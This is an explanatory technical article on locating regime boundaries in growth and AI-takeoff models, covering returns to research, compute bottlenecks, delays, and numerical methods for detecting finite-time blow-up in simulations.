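# Adaptive sampling to locate regime boundaries in growth and takeoff models

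## What is a regime boundary, and why search for it with simulation runs?

A regime is a set of parameter settings at which a simulation model behaves in qualitatively the same way, and a regime boundary is the surface in the model's parameter space that separates one regime from another. A simulation model is a computer program that calculates, step by step, how a system changes over time. Its parameters are the numbers that the user fixes before the program starts, such as the stiffness of a wing or the share of income that an economy saves. A run is one execution of the program at one setting of the parameters. The parameter space is the set of all possible settings, with one dimension for each parameter.

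*Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* (Betti, Chatzi and Tiso, 2026) gives an example from aeroelasticity, the study of how moving air and flexible structures act on each other. Depending on the flow and structural parameters, the aerodynamic damping is either positive, so that a vibration dies away, or negative, so that it grows. The boundary lies where the damping crosses zero. It has one dimension fewer than the parameter space, so it is a curve if there are two parameters and a surface if there are three. Finding it takes a rule that labels each run with its regime. The usual rule compares one output of the run with a threshold, giving one label to runs at or above the threshold and the other label to the rest.

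Growth models can have regimes too. At some parameter settings the simulated quantity keeps growing at a finite pace for ever, and at others it reaches infinity at a finite date. Much recent interest is in a feedback loop where AI systems do the research that improves AI software while the stock of computer chips stays fixed. Whether that loop fades or explodes in a model depends on a few parameters that nobody has measured well.

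### One equation, three behaviours

The simplest version of such a model is a single equation. Let A stand for software quality, measured by how much research work the software can do on a given set of chips. Then

dA/dt = cA^(1+ε)

The left side is the speed at which A rises. The positive constant c sets the overall pace, and the growth exponent ε sets how the speed changes as A grows. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, g = cA^ε, which is the proportional increase in A per unit of time.

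When ε is negative, g falls as A rises. A still grows without limit, but each doubling takes longer than the one before (ε = −1 gives a straight line, ε = −1/2 a quadratic curve). When ε = 0, g is constant and A grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. When ε is positive, g rises with A. Each doubling then takes 2^(−ε) times as long as the last, and because this factor is constant and less than 1, the doubling times add up to a finite total. A therefore passes every finite level before some date T*, called the blow-up time. This behavior is known as a finite-time singularity.

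The date itself follows from a short calculation, which Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out for growth equations in general. The time that A needs to climb a small step dA is dA divided by the speed. Adding up those times from the starting level A₀ to infinity gives

T* = ∫ dA / (cA^(1+ε)) = 1 / (c ε A₀^ε)

The initial growth rate is g₀ = cA₀^ε, so the blow-up time simplifies to T* = 1/(ε g₀). If ε is zero or negative, the sum is infinite and there is no finite-time blow-up.

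Suppose A starts at 1, with an initial growth rate of 0.69 a year. Steady exponential growth at that rate would double A every year.

| ε | A after 10 years | Blow-up time |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | about 20 | none |
| −0.05 | about 380 | none |
| 0 | about 1,000 | none |
| 0.05 | about 5,000 | 29 years |
| 0.5 | already infinite | 2.9 years |

The rows for ε = −0.05 and ε = 0.05 lie in different regimes, yet after one year A is 1.98 in the first and 2.02 in the second. Because ε is in the denominator of T*, the blow-up comes later and later as ε shrinks toward zero, with no upper limit. At ε = 0.005 it comes after about 290 years, so a run that stops after a century would look finite even though it belongs to the explosive regime. This makes it hard to label runs correctly from a finite computation.

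Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects a real quantity to reach infinity. The usual view is that the equation stops matching reality some time before T*, perhaps because software quality hits a ceiling, but may fit well over a large range until then. Ord also shows that faster-than-exponential growth always reaches infinity in finite time under the power law, but not under every equation. If dA/dt = A log A, A grows faster than any exponential, but the integral for the blow-up time diverges, so A stays finite at every date. The boundary at ε = 0 is therefore specific to the power-law family, and a different functional form can have a further regime between exponential growth and blow-up.

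### Why the boundary falls at r = 1

The exponent ε combines two opposing forces. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) illustrate them with a toy model. One AI researcher runs on a fixed set of chips and writes one paper a month. After two papers the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the second doubling of efficiency takes six papers and the third takes eighteen, the successive doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each doubling instead needs only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the doublings last 2 months, then 1.5, then about 1.1, and infinitely many doublings fit into 8 months. The tipping point between these cases is when each doubling needs twice as many papers as the last. The number of researchers also doubles each time, so every doubling takes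 two months and growth is exponential.

Economists write the same contest as an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995. In the notation of Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, it reads

(1/A) dA/dt = θ A^(−β) I^λ

where I is research input, such as the number of researchers, and θ is a constant. The parameter λ measures the returns to parallel effort. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast; below 1, they partly duplicate each other's work. The parameter β measures how fast ideas get harder to find as A rises. The ratio r = λ/β is the returns to research. Its meaning shows up when both A and I grow exponentially: the right side can stay constant only if β times the growth rate of A equals λ times the growth rate of I, so A grows r per cent for every one per cent of growth in input.

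Next, let AI supply all the research labour. Input is then the quality of the software times the fixed stock of computing power C that runs it, I = CA. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = θ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

which is the growth equation again, with c = θC^λ and ε = λ − β = β(r − 1). Since β is positive, ε has the same sign as r − 1. That is why Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives r > 1 as the exact condition for blow-up. The derivation needs both of its assumptions, fixed computing power and progress that comes from thinking alone. Epoch AI warns that if better software also depends on large experiments, whose computing needs do not fall as software improves, the simple model overstates the case for an explosion.

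Two settings can share r and still differ in timing. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is 1.2 and ε is 0.1. With λ = 0.3 and β = 0.25, r is still 1.2 but ε is 0.05, so from the same initial growth rate the blow-up takes twice as long to arrive. The regime label also doesn't determine how fast software improves in the first year. Eth and Davidson give an example of a fizzle with r = 0.7 and an initial doubling time of one month. Each doubling takes about 35 per cent longer than the last, but software still improves roughly thirtyfold in a bit under a year. At r = 3, each doubling takes 63 per cent as long as the one before.

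Papers in this field use r for different quantities. In Ord's paper, r is the whole exponent on A, 1 + λ − β, which is 1 + ε in the notation used here. Eth and Davidson define r as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles, which equals λ/β as long as parallel researchers do not get in each other's way (λ = 1). Both the exponent and the ratio λ/β put the boundary at 1, so a reader can carry a number from one paper to another without noticing the mistake, but away from 1 they generally differ. For example, λ = 0.9 and β = 0.3 give a ratio of 3 and an exponent of 1.6. From here on, r means λ/β.

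### Where to put the runs

The two-parameter model just described needs no simulation, because its boundary is the line λ = β. This known boundary makes the model a good test case for search methods. Richer models rarely have such a formula. For instance, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) links several research sectors to each other and to an economy whose output funds more research, and growth explodes if the combined feedback outweighs diminishing returns. Once a model also has ceilings, partial automation or delays, running it is often the practical way to learn which regime a parameter setting belongs to.

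Exploratory modelling centres on running a model many times over uncertain parameters instead of once at a best guess. Moallemi, Elsawah and Ryan (2018), in *Towards an Analytical Framework for Experimental Design in Exploratory Modeling*, point out that the way modellers choose their settings affects both the amount of computation and the conclusions, and that the field had given this choice little attention. A common starting point is a space-filling design, a set of runs fixed in advance and spread evenly over the parameter space. Deng, Kang and Lin (2025) review the main kinds in *Design of Experiments for Emulations*. A maximin design makes the smallest distance between any two runs as large as possible, and a minimax design keeps every point of the space close to a run. A Latin hypercube divides each parameter's range into as many equal slices as there are runs and puts exactly one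 run in each slice.

Spreading runs evenly across the parameter space is a poor way to find a boundary, though it is a sensible default for someone who wants to know the output everywhere. Suppose a square of two parameters is divided into a ten-by-ten grid, with one run in each cell. A straight boundary across the square passes through at most nineteen of the hundred cells. The other runs, at least four in five, fall wholly inside one regime and mostly confirm what neighbouring runs have already shown. On a finer grid the proportion of useful runs is even smaller. With ten thousand cells, the boundary crosses fewer than two hundred, or under 2 per cent. Extra parameters also increase the number of runs needed, since ten levels of each of five parameters already require 100,000. *Global Fitting of the Response Surface via Estimating Multiple Contours* (2019) notes that space-filling designs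 ignore the shape of the output, and *An adaptive strategy for sequential designs of multilevel computer experiments* (2021) adds that giving every region equal importance can be especially wasteful in many dimensions.

Adaptive sampling, which statisticians also call sequential design, chooses each run or small batch based on the results so far. With one parameter, this can be done by repeatedly halving an interval. If growth explodes at one end and fades at the other, the boundary lies between them (assuming there is only one). The next run goes in the middle, and the search continues in the half whose ends still have different outcomes. With several parameters, there is no single midpoint, so a statistical model guides the search. The modeller makes a modest number of initial runs, often in a small space-filling design, and fits a surrogate, a fast approximation that predicts the output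 at untried settings. An acquisition function then scores candidate settings, giving high scores where the boundary could plausibly pass and the surrogate's prediction is still uncertain. The modeller runs the top candidate, refits the surrogate, and repeats until the computing budget runs out or the estimated boundary stops moving.

The number of runs that adaptive sampling saves depends on the model and the shape of the boundary. In repeated trials, *Adaptive Design for Contour Estimation from Computer Experiments* (2025) found adaptive designs generally more accurate than designs that choose all the runs at once. The saving hardly matters for a single growth equation that a laptop solves in milliseconds, but it starts to matter when a run takes minutes or hours, or when there are many parameters.

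### Where the boundary lies, and which side of it the world is on

Locating a boundary shows at which settings a model explodes. Estimating how likely the real parameters are to fall in the explosive region takes evidence about the world, which more simulation runs can't provide. *Design of Computer Experiments for Optimization, Estimation of Function Contours* (2016) makes the related point that sequential designs are useful only if the model describes the real process well enough, which takes real data to check.

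There is little evidence on the value of r for AI software. Erdil and colleagues put r at about 0.83 for Stockfish, a chess program with unusually good records, but could not rule out a value above 1. Their 90 per cent interval is 0.82 to 2.42 for computer vision and 0.25 to 3.10 for linear programming. Only the interval for solvers of logical satisfiability problems, 1.28 to 6.90, lies entirely above 1. Each of these three intervals rests on a single data point for the growth of software efficiency. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, cite an estimate of 1.2 with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, and judge it about 50 per cent likely that the software loop alone would drive accelerating progress. In the simple model, the boundary is at r = 1 regardless of these estimates.

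The usual way to get such a probability from a model is Monte Carlo, which draws parameter settings at random from a distribution and counts outcomes. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* does this with log-uniform distributions, which give equal weight to equal ratios, so a value between 1 and 2 is as likely as one between 2 and 4. The answer can depend heavily on the range chosen for a parameter. If r is log-uniform between 0.25 and 2, one third of the probability lies above the boundary. Changing only the range, to between 0.5 and 4, raises that to two thirds.

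Ord expects the second question to stay hard for a related reason, because behaviour near the borderline is extremely sensitive to small differences and measurements of AI progress are rough and noisy. The two questions also call for different samples of runs. Monte Carlo draws settings in proportion to how plausible they are, so the share of runs that explode estimates the probability of an explosion. Adaptive sampling concentrates its runs around the boundary, so the share that explode does not estimate that probability.

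## Where do the boundaries lie in models of AI takeoff?

Published models of AI takeoff start from the growth equation in the last section, whose boundary is r = 1, and add things it leaves out: a limit on how good software can get, other sectors of the economy, a shortage of chips for experiments, research tasks that only people can do, or a lag before a discovery comes into use. Some of these additions move the boundary, while others only change what happens beyond it. The limit on software rules out infinite growth, so the modeller has to define "explosive" differently.

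### A ceiling on software

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden's model for Forethought starts on the day AI can do all the research at an AI company. The stock of chips stays fixed from then on, as in the one-equation model. The model simulates one doubling of software at a time and needs four inputs.

| Input | Meaning | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up | How many times faster software improves on the first day than in 2020–24 | 2 to 32 | 8 |
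| r₀ | Returns to software research on the first day | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Distance to the ceiling | Room for improvement, in years of AI progress at the recent pace | 6 to 16 | 11 |
| p | How many times the pace doubles if the number of parallel researchers doubles | 0.15 to 0.6 | 0.3 |

Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months, where a doubling is any improvement as useful as having twice as many AI researchers. With a speed-up of 8, the first doubling therefore takes 3/8 of a month, or about 11 days. Each step of the simulation then does four things:

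1. Software doubles.
2. The clock moves forward by the current doubling time, Dᵢ.
3. The next doubling time becomes Dᵢ × 2^(p(1/rᵢ − 1)).
4. r falls by r₀/N, where N is the number of doublings between the start and the ceiling.

Step 3 is the growth equation again. Research in this model has two inputs, thinking and computing power for experiments, each with an exponent of one half. A λ of 0.6 therefore becomes p = 0.3, and r is p/β. The exponent p(1/r − 1) then equals −ε. If r stayed at its starting value r₀, software would reach infinity in finite time whenever r₀ was above 1.

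Step 4 prevents that by lowering r as software improves. After i doublings, r has fallen to r₀(1 − i/N), so it reaches zero after N doublings, and software can never exceed 2^N times its starting level. Software growth accelerates only while r is above 1, which covers the first fraction 1 − 1/r₀ of the N doublings, or one sixth of them at the median r₀ of 1.2.

Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software, so a year of AI progress equals two years of software progress, or eight doublings. This puts the median ceiling 88 doublings away. With all four inputs at their medians, progress speeds up for about fifteen doublings, and the doubling time drops only from 11.4 days to about 8.6. If r₀ is 3.6 instead, progress speeds up for more than sixty doublings, and the shortest takes less than twenty minutes.

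Training a new AI system takes longer than twenty minutes, so Davidson and Houlden also try a variant in which developers use some of their software gains to shorten training runs, halving training time each time the pace of progress doubles. This replaces the exponent x in step 3 with x/(1 + |x|). The new exponent has the same sign as the old one, so the boundary for acceleration is still r = 1, but the acceleration is more gradual.

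Since no run reaches infinity, Davidson and Houlden classify runs by how much progress occurs within a single year, with cut-offs at three and ten years' worth. Three years' worth is 24 doublings. A speed-up twice as large makes the whole run exactly twice as fast, so one run with no speed-up is enough to find the critical speed-up for each choice of the other three inputs. The critical speed-up is the length in months of the shortest period containing 24 successive doublings, divided by 12. With p = 0.3 and the ceiling at 88 doublings, it is about 4.8 at r₀ = 1.2 and about 18 at r₀ = 0.8.

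The threshold boundary and the r = 1 boundary therefore differ in both directions. A run with r₀ = 0.8 and a speed-up of 32 makes three years of progress in less than seven months, although every doubling takes longer than the one before. A run with r₀ = 1.2 and a speed-up of 2 accelerates at first but never completes more than about eleven doublings in a year. The ten-year cut-off adds another sharp boundary, because any run whose ceiling is less than ten years of progress away fails it regardless of its other inputs.

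The straight-line fall in r is a guess. Davidson and Houlden think returns might collapse long before the ceiling, or might hold up until software is within a factor of ten of it. If they held up, a run with r₀ just above 1 would accelerate almost all the way to the ceiling. This would also move the threshold boundary a long way, but not the line r₀ = 1.

### Several loops at once

Software is one of several things that AI could improve. It could also design better chips, raise productivity in the rest of the economy, and do part of the work of producing goods, including chips. In the innovation-network model of Davidson and colleagues, written with Basil Halperin, Houlden and Anton Korinek, growth becomes explosive if

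f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/((1 − α)β_A) > 1

Each f is the share of tasks that AI performs in one sector: f_Y in producing goods, f_S in software research, f_H in hardware research, and f_A in research on everything else. Each β measures how fast ideas get harder to find in that sector (with λ set to 1). Capital's share of income is α. In this formula, A stands for the general productivity of the economy and S for software quality.

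A simplified version shows where the terms come from. Let the total supply of AI labour be X = S × H × K, where S is software, H is the quality of chips and K is the capital invested in them. If AI does a share f_S of software research and the number of human researchers is constant, then in steady growth the growth rate of S is f_S/β_S times that of X. Hardware works the same way. Capital grows as fast as the output that pays for it, and that output rises because AI does a share f_Y of the labour and because A improves. The production function then implies that the growth rate of K is [f_Y + f_A/((1 − α)β_A)] times that of X.

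The left side of the condition is the sum of the three parts, and it gives the percentage growth in X that results from 1 per cent growth in X. If that sum is above 1, the loop more than sustains itself.

Davidson and colleagues report that growth turns explosive once AI performs 13 per cent of tasks in every sector, 17 per cent in software and hardware research together, or 20 per cent in hardware research alone. Under the formula, the 20 per cent threshold for hardware alone implies that 1/β_H is 5, so β_H is 0.2. If β_S is 1, software adds 1, and the total of 6 gives a threshold of 1/6, or 17 per cent. Goods production adds another 1, and general research, with β_A = 3 and α = 1/3, adds 0.5. The total of 7.5 gives a threshold of 13 per cent.

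These round values reproduce all three thresholds, but other values would too, because the thresholds are rounded and fix 1/β_S only to between about 0.6 and 1.2. That leaves open whether full automation of software research alone would cross the boundary. The thresholds are so low because hardware contributes 5 of the 7.5. Doubling β_H to 0.4 would raise the threshold for hardware alone to 40 per cent and the threshold for all sectors to 20 per cent.

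Davidson and colleagues also simulate a case in which AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the work elsewhere, which leads to a singularity within six years. With the values above, the sum is about 1.3, of which software supplies 1 and hardware 0.25. The formula is enough to place this case in the explosive regime, but estimating when the singularity happens requires a simulation.

The earlier note by Davidson and colleagues on three feedback loops has a simpler form of the same rule, in which progress accelerates if the r values of the loops involved sum to more than 1. When AI does all the research in a sector, f/β is 1/β, which is that sector's r. In the note, r for chip technology is about 4, close to the 5 implied by the hardware threshold. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill give no figure for chip production but consider r robustly above 1, since twice as many robots can build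 twice as many robots and would probably also improve robot technology. The sum falls as each loop approaches its physical limits, so it can start above 1 and end below it.

### When research needs chips as well as thinking

In all these formulas, plentiful AI labour can make up for scarce computing power to some degree. Epoch AI warns that past some point extra researchers, human or artificial, may lack the computing power to run large experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) lists this among the strongest objections to a software explosion.

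Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which describes how easily one input can stand in for another. At σ = 0 the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. At σ = 1 each doubling of labour raises research output by the same percentage however little compute there is. Above 1, enough labour can do without additional compute. The usual formula for research effort with equal weights on labour L and compute C is

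F = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

and software then grows at a rate proportional to F^λ A^(−β). If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so the labour term vanishes as L goes to infinity and F approaches a limit set by compute. From then on the growth rate can only fall, because ideas keep getting harder to find. The table starts from equal amounts of labour and compute.

| σ | Most that unlimited AI labour can multiply research effort | Condition for blow-up |
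|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | never, if β is positive |
| 0.8 | 16 | never, if β is positive |
| 0.9 | 512 | never, if β is positive |
| 1 | no limit | λ/2 > β |
| above 1 | no limit | λ > β |

The boundary jumps at σ = 1. With the Forethought model's median values, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25, software progress is explosive by a comfortable margin at σ = 1.1 and by a narrow one at σ = 1, but fizzles at σ = 0.99. Just below 1, however, the limit is so far away that a run can accelerate through many doublings before compute holds it back. Under a threshold definition of "explosive", such as three years of progress in one year, the jump becomes a gradual change.

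In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimate σ for AI research from how AI developers divided their budgets between staff and computing power as relative prices changed. When they measure compute by its total amount, the two inputs are strong substitutes. When they account for experiments having to grow along with the largest models, σ is about 0, which makes the inputs strong complements. The estimate therefore falls on opposite sides of the boundary depending on how compute enters the equation. Whitfill and Wu warn that their figures for research compute and wages are weak.

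The evidence on the other side is mostly researchers' opinions. Davidson and Houlden cite five researchers who estimated how much AI progress would speed up if each human researcher were replaced by 30 AIs of equal ability, each thinking 30 times as fast. The geometric mean of their estimates was a fivefold speedup, which Davidson and Houlden translate into software progress 10 times as fast. In interviews for *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, researchers guessed that a tenfold cut in compute would slow them by only 40 per cent.

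With equal weights, the formula above allows a tenfold speed-up only if σ is at least 0.77, even with no duplicated effort, so the respondents can't believe in strong complementarity. But they were imagining conditions nobody has worked under, and their answers are compatible with a σ of 0.8 or 0.9, which would prevent blow-up in the long run. Davidson and Houlden set σ to exactly 1 in their model and flag this as an important assumption.

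### When some research still needs people

A different shortage can arise within cognitive work. The Forethought model and the AI Futures Project's 2025 model both treat research labour as a single quantity, so enough copies of a weak AI researcher can match a strong one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) instead divides research into many tasks, some of which AI can do and the rest of which only people can do. In this model, better technology raises both efficiency, the output AI produces per unit of computing power on the tasks it can do, and capability, the share of tasks it can do.

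Let η be the percentage rise in efficiency, and μ the percentage fall in the human-only share of tasks, for a 1 per cent rise in the level of technology. Tadepalli proves that software progress explodes if and only if two ratios both exceed 1:

r_E = λη/β (efficiency returns)
r_C = λμ/((1 − σ)β) (capability returns)

Here the elasticity σ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how well one research task can substitute for another. A surplus in one ratio can't make up for a shortfall in the other, so when r_E is plotted against r_C, the boundary is two straight segments that meet at (1, 1).

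If efficiency improves quickly but capability doesn't, the remaining human tasks limit research effort. However much computing power is available, research effort cannot exceed the number of human researchers multiplied by u^(−1/(1−σ)), where u is the human-only share. At σ = 0.5 and u = 0.1, AI can multiply the researchers' output by at most 100, and this limit rises only as u shrinks. If capability improves but efficiency doesn't, the same amount of AI labour has to cover more tasks, so each task gets less.

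Tadepalli estimates both ratios from recent trends. For efficiency, the computing power needed for a given result has been falling by about 0.92 a year in logarithmic terms, and staff numbers at AI laboratories have been growing by about 0.86 a year on the same scale, so r_E is 1.07. For capability, Tadepalli uses the time horizon measured by the evaluation organisation METR, which is the length of task that an AI system completes half the time. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Combining the software-driven part of that trend with the lengths of METR's test tasks gives r_C = 3.45.

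On these figures, AI research is just inside the explosive corner, about 7 per cent from the efficiency wall and far from the capability wall. In Monte Carlo draws over the uncertain inputs, 49 per cent fall on the explosive side. The σ value of 0.61 comes from GATE, Epoch AI's integrated assessment model of AI automation. Even at σ = 0, with Tadepalli's other estimates unchanged, r_C would still be about 1.35, because the human share of tasks shrinks fast enough to outweigh the bottleneck.

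That does not answer the objection about chips, though. In Tadepalli's model, compute runs the AI researchers, and the model has no experiments that need chips of their own. A low σ between thinking and experiments would still prevent an explosion that both of Tadepalli's ratios allow. The network model has a parallel result on the human side. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not overturn their conclusion as long as task automation advances fast enough.

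### How long one trip round the loop takes

In every formula so far, each improvement immediately helps produce the next. In practice, people or AI systems first have to design, train and deploy the new version. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and argues that it determines whether a true singularity is possible.

If each trip takes at least a day, only finitely many trips fit in before any given date. Each trip adds a finite amount to A, however large, so A is finite on every date. A can become infinite in a finite time only if infinitely many trips fit into that time, so the time per trip (the generation time) must shrink towards zero quickly enough for the sum of these times to be finite. Ord proves that a singularity occurs if and only if this condition holds and A grows without limit from trip to trip.

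The result can look odd in examples. If the nth trip takes 1/n of a year and multiplies A by 2^A, A grows extremely fast, but there is no singularity because the total time, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, is infinite. If the nth trip instead takes 1/n^1.01 of a year and adds only 1/n to A, A reaches infinity after about a hundred years.

Ray Solomonoff described a more natural case in 1985. If AI researchers run on the chips they are improving, and the first doubling of chip speed takes two years, the next takes one year and the one after that takes half a year, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

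Ord thinks generation times are highly unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops are very short, such as an AI system rewriting the software around itself in seconds, but they cover a small part of the work. Others, such as developing a successor to today's chip-printing machines, can take decades. If generation times have a floor, Ord expects super-exponential growth while they fall towards it, then very fast exponential growth, and finally a plateau. The hardware term that lowers the thresholds in the network model belongs to one of the slower loops.

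Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, prove a sharper result for one particular lag. They take the one-equation model and let research labour depend on software as it was a time D earlier, while the difficulty of finding ideas depends on software as it is now:

dA/dt = c A(t)^(1−β) × (k A(t − D))^λ

Here c and k are positive constants. Substituting B = A^β gives dB/dt = C × B(t − D)^r, where C is another constant. Any fixed D above zero removes the singularity, for every value of r. During the first interval of length D, the right side depends only on values of B from before the start, which are known and finite, so B stays finite throughout that interval. The same argument applies to each later interval.

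The boundary at r = 1 remains even with a delay, but r above 1 then leads to double-exponential growth instead of blow-up. In double-exponential growth, the logarithm of A itself grows exponentially, and here it doubles every D × log 2/log r, which is about 6.4 months for a three-month delay and r = 1.386. Once growth has settled into that pattern, software that is a thousand times better than at the start becomes a million times better about 6.4 months later, and a trillion times better 6.4 months after that. This run would count as finite under a test for a singularity, but almost certainly as explosive under a test for several years of progress in one year.

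The theorem covers a fixed delay in this one place. Li and colleagues note that it does not apply if a second feedback channel works without delay, and Ord shows that a singularity becomes possible again if the delay shrinks to zero fast enough. Delays shrink this way in the retraining variant of the Forethought model, where training times halve whenever the pace doubles and have no minimum.

Li and colleagues also analyse two changes that involve no delay. If ideas arrive at random moments and have random sizes, the blow-up date becomes uncertain, but the boundary stays at r = 1. Diverting a constant share of AI labour to other work, such as safety research, only postpones the blow-up. If the share left for improving software instead falls as A^(−γ), the boundary moves to r = 1/(1 − γ). At r = 1.386, γ must reach 0.279 to prevent a blow-up, which means diverting 47 per cent of AI labour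 once software is ten times better than at the start and 85 per cent once it is a thousand times better.

### What algebra settles and what it leaves to simulation

Most of these boundaries are formulas, so finding them takes no search. This is true of r = 1 with or without a fixed delay, the sum over sectors, the jump at σ = 1, Tadepalli's two walls and the diversion rule. Each describes what happens in the limit as A goes to infinity.

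Ord stresses that measurements over any finite stretch can neither confirm nor rule out a coming singularity without strong assumptions about the form of the equation. Faster growth further on can make up for weak growth in one range. Returns above 1 today are therefore some evidence for an explosion, but not proof of one.

The choice of A also matters. A quantity may grow faster than exponentially while its logarithm does not, although if one reaches infinity, so does the other. Other changes of scale can remove the infinity. For example, the average time an AI system works between errors may go to infinity on the day its reliability reaches 100 per cent, and Ord warns that METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like such a measure.

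Simulation is necessary for the other questions: how soon a blow-up comes in a model with several sectors, and where the boundary lies when a ceiling means it has to be defined by a threshold. Modellers have so far relied on sliders and Monte Carlo. Davidson and Houlden offer an online tool where readers can enter their own inputs, and for their headline results they draw the four inputs at random. Tadepalli takes 200,000 random draws, which requires almost no compute because each draw only has to go into a formula.

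The Forethought model can also be searched by brute force. A run takes around a hundred steps, and because the speed-up only rescales time, a grid with ten levels for each of the other three inputs needs only 1,000 runs. Adding σ and a deployment delay would bring the inputs to six. A fixed delay would not rescale with the speed-up, so the grid would have to cover all six inputs, which takes a million runs at ten levels each.

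## How can a finite computation tell that a run is explosive?

Ord's warning that finite measurements cannot confirm a coming singularity also applies to simulation runs. A run covers A only up to some finite level, so two models whose equations agree up to that level produce identical runs, even if A reaches infinity in one and stays finite forever in the other. Every label of "explosive" therefore rests partly on an assumption about what happens beyond the last computed point. That assumption depends on the solver and labelling rule, and some common choices put the boundary in the wrong place.

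### The integral test

The integral that gave the blow-up time of the power-law model also works for any other equation dA/dt = f(A) whose right side is positive at every level from A₀ upward:

T* = ∫ dA / f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity

A blows up if and only if this integral is finite, which is called the Osgood condition. The part of the integral below any finite level is always finite, so whether A blows up depends only on how f behaves at large A.

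Polyanin and Shingareva (2017), in *Numerical integration of blow-up problems on the basis of non-local transformations*, give two quicker checks. Blow-up requires the growth rate f(A)/A to rise without limit, and it is certain if f(A) eventually grows at least as fast as A^(1+κ) for some positive κ. A narrow band of functions meets the first condition but not the second, and classifying them requires the integral. These include the earlier example, A log A, and A(log A)^(1+c), which blows up for every positive c.

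A run inside that band can look like an ordinary explosive one. In the power-law model, a 1 per cent rise in A raises the growth rate by ε per cent, so a modeller might estimate ε from the slope of the log of the growth rate against log A. For dA/dt = A log A, that slope is 1/ln A, or 0.072 when A is a million. For dA/dt = A(log A)², it is 2/ln A, which is also 0.072 when A is a trillion. The first model never blows up, yet it can give the same positive slope as the second, which does.

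A lower bound on the growth rate can prove a blow-up. If dA/dt is at least g(A) at all times and all levels from A₀ upward, and the integral of 1/g from A₀ to infinity is finite, then A blows up no later than the date that integral gives. Polyanin and Shingareva apply this to dA/dt = A³ + h(t), with A starting at 1 and h never negative. Whatever h is, the blow-up comes by t = 1/2, because the solution without h blows up then. A finite run of a growth model could therefore be labelled explosive if a lower bound of this kind were proven for growth beyond the run's last point.

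No general method can replace such case-by-case arguments. Huynh (2024), in *A simple geometric construction of an ODE with undecidable blow-ups*, built a smooth system of differential equations that blows up exactly when a universal computer halts on a given input, and no algorithm can decide for every input whether the computer halts. According to *Solvable Initial Value Problems Ruled by Discontinuous Ordinary Differential Equations* (2024), the blow-up problem is undecidable even when the right-hand sides are polynomials. These results imply little about any particular growth model, and Huynh notes that rigorous numerical methods can verify blow-up in some cases.

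### What goes wrong with fixed time steps

The simplest solver, Euler's method, moves time forward by a fixed step h and adds h × f(A) to A. This solves a different model from the one the user wrote down, because the step acts like a generation time that never shrinks. By Ord's argument about generation times, A therefore stays finite at every date, however fast f grows.

In practice the program continues past T* until A exceeds the largest number that standard computer arithmetic can hold, about 1.8 × 10^308. This happens with dA/dt = A², starting from A = 1, whose exact solution, 1/(1 − t), blows up at t = 1.

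| Time step | Computed A at t = 1.1 | Time of overflow |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 2.2 |
| 0.01 | about 10^23 | 1.14 |
| 0.001 | already overflowed | 1.017 |

The exact solution no longer exists at t = 1.1, but the coarsest run gives an ordinary-looking value of 9.9 there. A modeller who used that step size and stopped the run at t = 1.5 would label it finite.

More elaborate fixed-step methods have the same problem. Polyanin and Shingareva report that explicit methods, which compute each step from values already known, all pass through T* and then overflow, and that the cause is hard to work out. Implicit methods, which solve an equation for each new value, fail before T*, when the computed solution suddenly turns negative. If the growth equation has a fractional exponent such as 1.39, the program cannot raise the negative value to that power and cannot continue.

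Overflow is not evidence of a singularity either. Under dA/dt = A log A (natural logarithm), starting from A = 10, A passes 10^308 at t = 5.7, and an accurate solver stops there with an overflow error. The exact solution remains finite for all t.

### Using log A as the clock

Computing x = ln(A/A₀) instead of A avoids overflow in any realistic run, because x is only about 709 when A has grown 10^308-fold. Li and colleagues solve their delayed model this way, since its double-exponential growth would soon overflow. But if there is a singularity at T*, x also goes to infinity there, so a fixed time step still fails.

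The better remedy is to swap the roles of time and growth. The program advances x by a fixed amount and computes how long that growth took:

dt/dx = 1/g, which is e^(−εx)/g₀ in the power-law model

When ε is positive, the right side shrinks smoothly toward zero, and the computed time settles at T*. Polyanin and Shingareva compared this method with others on dA/dt = A², following A up to 50 with a maximum error of 0.1 per cent. It needed 25 grid points, compared with 213 when time was treated as a function of A and 164 when progress was measured by the length of the curve, a common general-purpose method. A variant that measured progress by the logarithm of the speed dA/dt needed 17.

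A model with several variables can use the same clock by dividing every equation by the growth rate of one variable. This works only while that variable keeps rising. When growth may reverse, Polyanin and Shingareva recommend starting in ordinary time and switching clocks once both A and its growth rate have become large, for example 30 times their starting scale.

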